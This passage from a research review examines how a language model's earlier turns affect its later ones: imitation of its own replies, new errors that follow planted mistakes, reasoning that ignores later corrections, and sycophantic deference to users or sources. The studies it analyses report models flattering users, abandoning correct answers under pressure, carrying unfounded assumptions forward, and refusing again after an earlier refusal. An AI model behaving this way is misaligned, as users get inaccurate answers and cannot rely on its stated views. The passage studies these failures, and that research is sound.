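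## Models that repeat their own earlier turns and reasoning

The experiments on clarifying questions did not show whether a model's own history leads it to waste a turn. Other researchers have altered that history by shortening it, inserting mistakes or removing the model's replies. Earlier turns affected later ones in all of these experiments, but not always in the same way.

A model can copy the form of an earlier turn (its wording, layout or action), and it can also endorse the content, treating what the turn said as true. Suppose the agent in the fare example has already sent three fare queries, each introduced by "Let me check the fare". A fourth would copy the form, and the agent could send it without being wrong about the fare. If the agent has told the user that no direct route exists and now suggests a train, it endorses the content, perhaps in new words. Only endorsement is belief-consistency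 as Kim and colleagues meant it. Rewording an earlier turn without changing its meaning should reduce copying, whereas correcting its meaning should reduce endorsement.

### Attention to matching positions in earlier replies

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, use the term conversational inertia for a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies. Prompts often include a few worked examples, and models are good at following them. In a long agent run, the model's own replies look like such examples, so it tends to imitate them even though nobody has checked that they are good.

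Wan and colleagues' first evidence is a pattern in the model's attention. When the model writes the tenth token of a reply, for instance, it attends strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. This appears as diagonal stripes on a plot of the attention weights. To measure the pattern, they added up the weight within five tokens of the matching position. In Qwen3-8B, this was about 2.1% of all attention, while the earlier replies as a whole received 9.0%. Attention to earlier replies grew as runs got longer, but attention to the inputs from the environment stayed roughly constant.

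The measure doesn't subtract the share that evenly spread attention would produce. The band around each matching position is 11 tokens wide, so if replies were 50 tokens long, about 22% of evenly spread attention to earlier replies would fall inside the band. The measured share was about 23%. The stripes are visible on the plots, so there is some real alignment, but its strength is hard to judge without knowing the reply lengths.

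Alignment doesn't necessarily mean copying an action either. Agent replies usually have a fixed layout, a thought followed by an action, so matching positions often contain the same kind of word. The model could use these positions to keep the layout while choosing a different action. Wan and colleagues point to earlier work on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They present this as a plausible mechanism and say they have not established that the attention pattern causes worse performance.

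Repeated actions are more direct evidence. Qwen3-8B repeated its previous action 22% of the time in a maze and 28% of the time in a crafting game, compared with 17% and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Moving in the same direction twice is often right in a maze, so the crafting figures are stronger evidence.

### The same state with long and short histories

To isolate the effect of older turns, Wan and colleagues had the model choose an action twice at each step, once with a long history and once with only the recent turns. The task and the current state were the same both times. They then carried out the action chosen with the long history and added its result to both histories, so that the next two choices also started from the same state.

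They used these pairs mainly as training data. Their evidence that long histories make actions worse comes from complete runs on eight tasks, including household chores, online shopping and puzzles. They compared three ways of managing the history. The first kept all of it, up to a cap that depended on the task. The second kept a sliding window of the last six turns. The third, periodic clearing, let the history grow to 12 turns and then cut it back to the most recent turn. The table gives average scores out of 100.

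| Model | Full history | Sliding window | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Contrary to the averages, GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on two tasks. On household chores, it scored 62.0 with the full history, 52.5 with the window and 54.5 with clearing. On online shopping, the scores were 45.5, 37.8 and 39.8. An agent doing these tasks benefits from remembering which cupboards it has opened or which products it has looked at, so losing this information may have hurt performance more than reducing inertia helped.

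Qwen3-8B also needed some history. It averaged 62.2 when it could see only one earlier turn at every step, compared with 68.9 with periodic clearing. But keeping more turns after each clearing lowered its average, to 67.1 with three turns and 62.1 with six.

These comparisons don't show that imitation makes long histories harmful. Clearing removes the environment's results along with the model's replies, and it shortens the text, which can help for unrelated reasons. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.8 when a summary replaced the cleared turns, almost the same as with clearing alone. Wan and colleagues infer that summaries help mainly by removing the old turns.

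### Good and bad opening moves in a maze

In a maze test, Wan and colleagues started every run from the same square but gave the model one of two invented histories of earlier moves. The good history (left, left, up, up) led directly to that square. The bad one (right, left, right, left) wasted moves by going back and forth, but neither contained a false statement.

The model did much worse after the bad opening under all three ways of managing the history. It reached the goal in 2 of 64 runs (3.1%) with the sliding window and in 21 of 64 (32.8%) with periodic clearing. The window dropped the four planted moves after a few steps, but by then the model had replaced them with its own moves in the same pattern. Clearing left only one earlier move in view, which isn't enough to show a back-and-forth pattern.

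This is good evidence that unproductive turns can lead to more of them even when nothing in the prefix is false. It also looks more like the model is copying the form of earlier turns than endorsing their content, since a move to the left makes no claim for it to believe. However, the two openings passed through different squares and so gave the model different information about the walls, which could explain part of the difference.

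### Training on short-history actions

Wan and colleagues used the paired actions to train the models against inertia. They discarded pairs in which both actions were the same, then trained the model to prefer the short-history action $a^{\text{short}}$ to the long-history action $a^{\text{long}}$. With $C$ as the short history, the training increases

$$\log\frac{\pi(a^{\text{short}}\mid C)}{\pi_0(a^{\text{short}}\mid C)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^{\text{long}}\mid C)}{\pi_0(a^{\text{long}}\mid C)},$$

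where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_0$ the probability under the original. If the original model gives each action a probability of 0.3 and training changes these to 0.4 and 0.2, the expression rises from 0 to $\log 2$. Nobody checks which action was actually better. The method relies on short-history actions being better on average.

With periodic clearing, the training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5. Llama's rose only from 59.2 to 59.8, which could easily be chance, since the standard errors reported for Qwen's averages were about half a point. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker inertia before training, and its lower rates of repeated actions fit that explanation. With the full history, training improved Qwen's average from 54.4 to 59.0, while Llama's fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9.

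In Qwen, attention to matching positions also fell by more than 10%, a larger drop than in attention to earlier replies in general. But the same training changed which actions the model chose, so the lower attention could be a result of less repetition instead of its cause.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) separates form from content more clearly. It tested small models that had just seen one of their tool calls fail. Error messages often quote the failed call, which puts it in the prefix a second time. Quoting the call made the models about twice as likely to repeat it, and explicitly telling them not to didn't help.

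Replacing the quoted call with a description of the failure cut the probability of repeating the call by a factor of roughly 550,000. The description kept the diagnosis but omitted the call's exact text. When the models always chose the most likely next token, none of them repeated the call. If the repeats had come from a persisting belief that the call was right, they should have occurred under either wording. The test counts only exact repeats, so it would miss a slightly reworded version of the same bad call.

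Models show a similar pattern when they retry failed programs. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small code models that saw their own failed program with models that tried the problem again without seeing it. The retry was nearly identical to the failed program 33–68% of the time when the model saw that program, and 2–14% of the time when it didn't. Retrying without seeing the failed program also gave better results overall. Similarity alone isn't a fault, because the right repair may change a single character. The disadvantage of seeing the failed program was smaller for the largest model, which had seven billion parameters, apparently because its failed programs were better starting points.

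### New mistakes after old ones

An earlier mistake can make later mistakes more likely even when the model has nothing to copy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

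The task is trivial for a single turn, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. If a model is correct with a constant probability $p$ at each turn, the number of turns it can complete before its chance of a flawless run falls to one half is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

For $p = 0.99$, this gives 69 turns. But the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning first, fell below one half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversations went on.

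Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, including in larger models.

Sinha and colleagues score only the latest addition. If the true total is 40 but the history shows 45, and the next word is worth 12, an answer of 57 counts as correct. Accepting the earlier error therefore doesn't lower a model's score, so the falling accuracy reflects new errors rather than the old one carried forward.

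Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled history with more errors. This resembles Andreas's account, in which a model infers from the text what kind of author is writing. In the running-total task, the model would infer that the author is bad at arithmetic. This kind of consistency with the history is different from accepting what the history says.

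### Reasoning that outlives new information

Endorsement of content is easier to see when users supply facts gradually. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented mathematics and programming problems over several messages. In some conversations, each message added a fact. In others, which used only mathematics, the first message gave the whole problem with some wrong values, which the user then corrected one at a time. They use the term contextual inertia for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning in such conversations.

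In one of their conversations, the user asked for the total cost of a man's physical therapy and explained over several turns that he went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each session. Before learning the price, the model assumed that insurance would cover 80% of the cost, though nothing the user said supported this. When the user gave the price as 125 dollars an hour, the model calculated the correct total of 3,000 dollars, but then treated its earlier guess as fact, subtracted the insurance, and answered 600 dollars.

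To find out how common this was, Chen and colleagues collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer and had GPT-4o identify the cause. It attributed 70–90% of the errors to earlier replies that were either wrong or became misleading once new information arrived. It attributed the rest to new mistakes in the final turn.

This estimate depends heavily on GPT-4o's judgement because Chen and colleagues did not replace the earlier replies to see whether the final error disappeared. They also considered only problems that the model usually solved when given all the information at once. This excludes problems that were too hard for the model, but it also leaves fewer errors with causes unrelated to the conversation.

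Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate, on a five-point scale, how similar the reasoning in each final answer was to that in the previous reply. Most final answers were very similar, and the distribution of ratings was much the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge gave a similar result. They conclude that models stick to their earlier reasoning indiscriminately.

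There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, the paper classified a history as high quality if it led to a correct final answer and as low quality if it led to a wrong one, so a conversation that recovered from a bad reply would count as high quality. Second, a similarity score of 4 out of 5 covers answers that keep the same reasoning and change only the numbers. A model should do this when a user corrects a price, so high similarity is a fault only when the repeated content is wrong.

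Repeated sampling shows that the conversation history made correct answers less likely, but that the models could often still reach them. When information arrived gradually, the success rate of a single attempt fell by more than 20% on average, while the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell by less than 7%.

Ordinary training on correct answers fixed much of the problem. Chen and colleagues also tested their own method, which adds a reward for answers to which the original model would have assigned a high probability if it had received all the facts in one message. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

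| Conversation | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts added | 63.8% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Facts corrected | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |

Such training can discourage false assumptions because they cost the model its reward, which a harmless repeated query does not.

### Whether reasoning models escape

Sinha and colleagues report that earlier mistakes in the running-total task did not affect models that reason before answering. Chen and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since they traced over 70% of the failures of two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and o3, to earlier replies.

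The two results are compatible. The 70% is a share of the failures, so it could stay high even if reasoning made failures much rarer. In another test, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on math problems whose facts were added gradually was 67.0% without reasoning and 78.8% with it. The tasks also differ, because a model that reasons about a running total only has to do one addition carefully and isn't penalized for an error in the previous total. In the therapy example, careful arithmetic wouldn't help unless the model also checked where the insurance came from.

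### Repeating answers that are not the model's own

A model may also repeat an answer it would not have produced itself. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put randomly chosen wrong answers to difficult science questions into conversations with seven open models. When the models answered wrongly, they often chose one of the planted answers, and longer series of mistakes made them more susceptible. Seeing an earlier answer also made them more confident, even when that answer was wrong. Tran's probe also gave wrong answers higher scores when the model repeated them.

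*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that a short note naming the right answer corrected 80.2% of a model's wrong answers when the conversation contained no earlier turn, but only 23.3% when the conversation first replayed the model's own reasoning. The replay also made the model less likely to change its answer without any advice, which explains part of the gap, but a 40-point drop remained after accounting for this. Replaying a correct answer protected it against bad advice. Most of that protection remained when the text was presented as a quotation instead of the model's own turn, so commitment to its own past statements can't be the main reason for the protection.

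### Outdated interpretations

A reply can be reasonable when the model writes it and become wrong later. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, tested this with requests that had more than one plausible meaning, followed by a clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 50.0% of the tasks when the clarified version came first but 42.8% when the ambiguous one did, although it ended up with the same information. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. If the models had simply favored the latest message, they should have done better when the ambiguous version came first, because the clarification then came last. Traces of the old interpretation were most common in code, where an early assumption can shape the whole program. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that other effects of order could contribute.

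In a small follow-up, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge no longer found any traces of the old interpretation. This suggests that models often patch an earlier answer when they should rebuild it. Giving the model a summary of the conversation also raised success but increased the traces, probably because most summaries presented an unresolved question as settled.

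### Removing replies from real conversations

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need their earlier replies. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer each later message in 350 real conversations using different parts of the history, and GPT-5 compared the answers. Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the most recent exchange, often worked as well as keeping everything. Deleting the whole history made the answers clearly worse, although 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. In the main test, the earlier replies came from the original conversations, so the models were mostly reading another assistant's words.

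Huang and colleagues also looked for errors and habits that had spread from earlier replies, which they call context pollution, and found them in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). In one conversation, a user asked for code using one method of grouping data and later requested a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the pollution disappeared in all 96 cases they retested.

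Length alone therefore can't explain these cases, but the complete disappearance is less striking than it looks, because removing the earlier replies leaves a judge almost nothing to recognize as carried over. Huang and colleagues also retested only replies the judge had already flagged, and some of those might not have been flagged on a second attempt with the original history.

### Repeated content across turns

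Repetition also increases as conversations get longer, at least by one measure. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models in conversations that began with a harmful-sounding request from a user with a harmless purpose. They listed the information that would help the user, about 18 items per request, and measured the share of items in each reply that had appeared earlier. When the user never clarified the purpose, this share rose from 44.2% at turn 4 to 59.2% at turn 12. When the user did clarify it, the share rose from 36.2% to 77.4%. Much of the second increase probably comes from the list running out. If earlier replies had covered 14 of 18 items, a reply that covered items at random would repeat about 78% of them on average. Some simulated users also rephrased the same question, which makes repetition a natural response. The figures therefore show that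 later replies contain less new information, but not that models were imitating their earlier replies.

### Clean, faulty and outdated histories

These experiments differ in what was wrong with the history, which determines how they bear on unproductive turns after a clean prefix.

| Experiment | Earlier turns | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, correct history | Clean | Nothing specific, but accuracy fell with length |
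| Sinha and colleagues, planted errors | Faulty | A tendency to make new errors |
| Wan and colleagues, bad maze opening | Wasteful, but nothing false | A pattern of moves |
| *Feedback That Backfires* | Faulty, with the failure reported | The exact call |
| Chen and colleagues, facts added | Often faulty or premature | Reasoning and false assumptions |
| Chen and colleagues, facts corrected | Outdated | Reasoning based on old values |
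| Lin and colleagues | Outdated | An earlier interpretation |

Only the first row concerns a fully clean history, and the outcome there was wrong arithmetic, not a needless turn. The maze test is more relevant because it measured wasted moves and involved no false claims, but its bad opening was already unproductive. It can help explain why an agent sends a fourth fare query after three, but it does little to explain why the agent sent the second query after a run of useful steps.

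### When clearing the history backfires

Clearing the history can remove information the agent still needs. Wan and colleagues ran 50 household tasks 16 times each with periodic clearing, which lets the history grow to 12 turns before each cut, and with the six-turn sliding window. Periodic clearing had a success rate at least 30 points higher on nine of the tasks, some of which required the agent to remember what it had already inspected. The sliding window led by that much on only one task. But a longer history could also keep the agent stuck. In one task, the agent with periodic clearing met an unexpected result, concluded that the task was impossible and kept trying to exit until the next clearing.

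A history that contains a mistake may help a model recover from later ones if it also contains the repair. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. They may have reused the earlier solution. Some types of error may also be easier to recover from, which would make recovery more likely both times.

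Deleting a mistake from an agent's history doesn't undo its effects. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments establishing self-conditioning had no environment outside the conversation. If an agent books the wrong flight and the turn is deleted, the booking remains, but the agent has no record of what to cancel. The paper also cites an experiment in which deleting a failed step and retrying from a clean context led to the most repeats of the failed call. Describing the failure without quoting the call, as *Feedback That Backfires* did, may avoid both problems, because the agent keeps the information but has no exact wording to copy.

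## How consistency with earlier turns relates to sycophancy

A model can be influenced by its own earlier replies and by what users say they think the answer is. If an agent keeps repeating a mistake that the user has accepted, it may be agreeing with its own earlier turn, with the user, or with the conversation as a whole, and its reply would look the same in all three cases.

### Three kinds of agreement

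The fare example shows where the three kinds of agreement predict different replies. The tool returned 220 dollars, which is 154 pounds.

| Situation | Agree with own earlier turns | Agree with the user | Agree with the conversation as a whole | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent said 154 pounds, and the user insists on 180 | Keep 154 | Change to 180 | Keep 154, because the tool result supports it | Keep 154 |
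| The agent misread the fare and said 141, and the user says 154 | Keep 141 | Change to 154 | Change to 154, because the tool result supports it | Change to 154 |
| The agent said no direct route exists, and the user asks about trains | Suggest a train | Suggest a train | Suggest a train | Look up the real airport codes |
| The agent has said nothing yet, and the user says the fare is 150 | No prediction | Accept 150 | Accept 150 | Query the fare |

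In the third row, all three kinds of agreement lead to the same wrong reply. This is probably common, since users often build on what a model has just told them. When the user disputes what the agent said, agreeing with the user and agreeing with the agent's earlier statements lead to different replies. The conversation as a whole includes both sides, so we can isolate agreement with it only when something else in the prefix, such as a tool result, supports one of them.

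A model can also keep agreeing with a user across unrelated questions. After accepting a wrong answer about computing, it may accept one about geography, even though consistency with its first reply doesn't require this.

### Whether one sycophantic reply leads to another

Simhi and colleagues tested for such habits in refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, counting a wrong answer to a trivia question as hallucination. They ran three open models through 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of six datasets, and marked each reply as showing the behaviour (+) or not (−).

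They described each sequence of marks as a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one:

$$T = \begin{bmatrix} P(+\mid +) & P(-\mid +) \\ P(+\mid -) & P(-\mid -) \end{bmatrix}$$

The trace is the sum of the two diagonal entries, which are the chances of staying in each state. Since $P(-\mid -) = 1 - P(+\mid -)$, we can rewrite it as

$$\text{trace} = 1 + P(+\mid +) - P(+\mid -).$$

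If the previous reply makes no difference to the next one, the trace is 1. A trace of 1.57 for refusal means a refusal was 57 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after a compliant reply.

But Simhi and colleagues kept each conversation on one topic by always following a question with the most similar one remaining, and this ordering alone can raise the trace. Suppose a model with no memory gets 80% of cricket questions wrong and 20% of questions about capitals, with equal numbers of each. If consecutive questions always share a subject, a wrong answer means the subject is cricket with probability 0.8, so the next answer is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a right answer, that probability is 0.32, so the trace is 0.68 + (1 − 0.32) = 1.36 without any carryover.

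Two further tests in the same work help here. One shuffled the questions. The other, on Llama 3.1 8B only, drew from a pool of 200 questions, so that the same question came up in several conversations, sometimes after a reply with the behaviour and sometimes after one without it. Simhi and colleagues list the diagonal entries for this test but not the traces, which the last column gives. (The labels of the two entries look swapped, but this doesn't affect their sum.)

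| Behaviour | Dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy | User suggests the right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy | User suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
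| Hallucination | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Simhi and colleagues attribute the drop after shuffling to the loss of a coherent topic, which they say weakens the influence of earlier turns. But a memoryless model would show the same drop. The last column is better evidence of carryover, and it suggests an effect of about 3 to 20 percentage points. It is also evidence against their conclusion that refusal carries over most strongly, because most of the apparent carryover in refusal disappears once the question is the same, while more of it remains for sycophancy. But even this test did not assign the previous reply at random, so other differences between the conversations could explain part of the effect.

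The row in which the user suggests the right answer calls for some caution. These users said they were usually wrong and invited correction, and a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not plainly confirm their answer. The researchers detected confirmation by searching for phrases such as "yes" and "that's correct". Read literally, this rule would count "This is true" as sycophantic, even though the demonstration at the start of each conversation used that reply. A hand check of 900 labels across all the datasets found only 6.5% wrong on average, but a model that just kept the same terse style could still have raised this trace. The row with wrong suggestions is closer to what people usually mean by sycophancy.

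Larger models gave similar results when consecutive questions resembled each other. With wrong suggestions, the trace was 1.05 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5, so there was little or no sign that agreeing once made either model agree again. With right suggestions, the traces were 1.23 and 1.40, respectively. The hallucination traces ranged from 1.02 to 1.14. Simhi and colleagues did not test refusal in these models because the providers' own filters would have interfered.

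They also looked for a counterpart in the hidden states. For each model and dataset, they separately averaged the hidden states at the start of replies with and without the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. Across the 18 combinations, this angle had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the trace. They call this a geometric trap, in which it is hard for a model to move from one region of hidden states to the other.

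The shuffled conversations count against that reading, because their angles stayed about the same while their traces fell towards 1. A wide angle therefore doesn't by itself keep a model in place. For Llama on SORRY-Bench, for example, the angle was 67 degrees with similar questions and 69 with shuffled ones. Refusals had the widest angles, perhaps because they tend to start with different words from other replies. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

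### Hiding a model's first answer from it

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied whether a model could see its first answer, to separate its pull towards that answer from its pull towards someone else's. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, and recorded its answer and the probability it gave to each option. They then asked again, either showing the first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also included invented advice attributed to another model, and stated that model's accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out.

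| Condition | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All advice combined | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The question and the advice were the same whether or not the model could see its answer, so any tendency to please the user or defer to the adviser was present in both cases. Sycophancy alone therefore can't explain why the model held on to its answer so much more when it could see it, but self-consistency can.

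Chance accounts for some of the difference. The model picked its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, so when it couldn't see its earlier answer, it would sometimes give a different one. But showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, which random picking doesn't explain. The model's own answer contained no new evidence, so an ideal reasoner's confidence would have stayed the same.

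Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the bias. It persisted when all the relevant facts were in the prompt, so it didn't come from relying on the prompt over memory. They also gave the model an easy task, judging which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. So the model wasn't just copying the answer it was shown, although it might copy more on questions that are hard for it.

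In the last row of the table, the bias vanished when the prompt credited the answer to another model, which suggests that authorship matters. *Position Matters More Than Channel* found nearly the opposite: a replayed answer protected the model against bad advice even when it appeared as a quotation. That experiment replayed the model's reasoning, while Kumaran and colleagues showed only an answer letter. Perhaps reasoning can persuade a model no matter who wrote it, but the model can judge a letter alone only by its source.

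The experiment also revealed a strong pull in the other direction. Let $p$ be the model's confidence in its first answer and $a$ the adviser's accuracy. After opposing advice, an ideal reasoner's confidence would be

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a},$$

which is below one half exactly when $p < a$. If the model is 80% confident and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 96%. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, it usually switched if its confidence was below 77%. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice had close to the right effect.

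Kumaran and colleagues take this asymmetry as further evidence against pure sycophancy, because they think a sycophantic model would also give too much weight to agreement. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of shown and hidden answers, because a sycophantic model has nothing to concede to an adviser who already agrees with it. The adviser was also another model rather than the user, so the experiment measured deference to advice in general. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less when those answers were shown to them. All of these models are now old.

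### An alleged earlier argument

A model's earlier words can also lead it to abandon its current answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the question in a new session. If it was right, it saw its own argument for a wrong answer, with no sign that the user disagreed. In half the tests, the prompt included a note that the model had written the argument in an earlier session.

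The models abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time without the note and 55.7% with it. The rate rose in all seven models, by between 0.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, which gave up nearly every answer even without the note, and 18.7 points in Qwen3.5-4B. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

If the models only tended to keep their latest answer, the note should not have made them abandon it more often. They seem to give extra weight to any statement attributed to them. However, no test attributed the argument to another named author, so any attribution might have had this effect. The note could also have served as evidence, since learning that you once argued for a different answer is a fair reason to doubt the current one.

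### What it means when a disputed answer changes

Sycophancy tests usually report how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) compared the model's reply after each objection with its reply in a control that left out only the objection. They ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

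How often a model changed its verdict depended heavily on how the user objected. On short moral scenarios, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user fairly confidently stated the opposite view, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without stating a view. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten of the models, the ranking under stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under disputes. The two rankings became more similar when the models had to answer yes or no, so the answer format explains some of the separation, but a single sycophancy score could still combine two different weaknesses.

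Huang and Zhang also measured how much an earlier answer keeps a model from changing its answer when nobody objects. A model that ignored its earlier answer would change as often as two independent attempts differ. For answers the model seldom gives, a bare verdict in the conversation cut the changes to 53% of that rate, and a verdict with a written rationale cut them to 37–40%. Yet the rationale gave little protection against a user with a fairly confident opposing opinion. On answers the models usually give, it reduced the opinion's effect by an average of only 3.1 percentage points compared with the bare verdict.

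Arithmetic problems have one right answer, so a model that changes its answer may be either correcting a mistake or giving in to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when there was no objection and in 70–91% under most of the polite objections. At least 84% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side, and the model was far more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. Under a fairly confident opposing opinion, 98% of its replies without visible calculations switched sides. Sonnet used the objection as a prompt for a repair turn, but a simple count of changed answers would record that repair as sycophancy.

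The conversation history could also make a mistake harder to correct. When Huang and Zhang planted a derivation with one wrong step, Sonnet 4.6 held on to the resulting wrong answer more firmly against disputes than when it saw the wrong value alone. Belief-consistency would predict this, but the evidence comes from one model and 21 groups of problems, and the protection that a correct derivation gave did not clearly reappear on new problems.

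### Stated beliefs over long conversations

These tests use one or two exchanges. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied much longer contexts in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their position on a question, gave them an activity, then asked again. In the debate activity, two models argued over moral dilemmas and safety questions. In the persuasion activity, one model tried to change another's mind over ten rounds. In the other two activities, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did their own web research, then answered survey questions about politics. The researchers also measured behaviour, using tasks in which each choice of action or tool implied a position. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed.

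| Activity | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, actions | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated | Claude 4 Sonnet, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

The agents' stated positions shifted within the first few rounds of persuasion, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An agent's answers about its views are therefore an imperfect guide to what it will do later in a run.

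The debate and persuasion results don't show whether models changed sides because of a tendency to agree with their partner or because the arguments were convincing. The reading condition is more informative because the context contained neither a user's opinion nor earlier arguments by the model. Positions still changed, by up to 27.2% in Grok 4, so text can shift a model's stated view without either self-consistency or sycophancy. The smallest shifts may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question by chance.

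### Whether sycophancy has its own internal cause

A user's opinion is also text in the context, so deference to users might be one case of a general tendency to accept claims in the context. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They added false claims to multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models could answer correctly, and varied who made the claim. The models accepted a false claim somewhat more often when it came from a user than from an unnamed third party, and much more often when it came from an apparently credible source. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

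The prospect of the user's approval did not seem to matter much. The models deferred to the user's false belief at about the same rate when they expected the user to see the answer as when they expected only a private grader to see it. But in both cases the models were told that only correctness would count, which may have suppressed any attempt to please the user.

Models that resisted users also tended to resist good evidence. In a test where half the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%.

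To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues identified the weights that supported sycophantic replies in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on a sycophantic reply, which is high when the reply is unlikely, then setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

A large positive score means removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely. The researchers protected the weights most important for ordinary answers and set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero. Sycophancy fell, even with new questions and wordings, and general abilities were nearly unchanged. But the models also became less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources.

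When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples reproduced 70–85% of the original weights, so deference to users and deference to sources overlap, but far from completely.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, emphasize the other side of this. They compared a wrong answer from a "verified source" with the same answer from a user claiming expertise, and found a direction in the hidden states associated with each. They then removed one direction $v$ at a time by subtracting the hidden state's component along it:

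$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

The table shows how this changed the rate at which Qwen3.5-27B accepted wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Direction removed | Accepting the source's answer | Accepting the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant persona | 0.0 | −0.4 |

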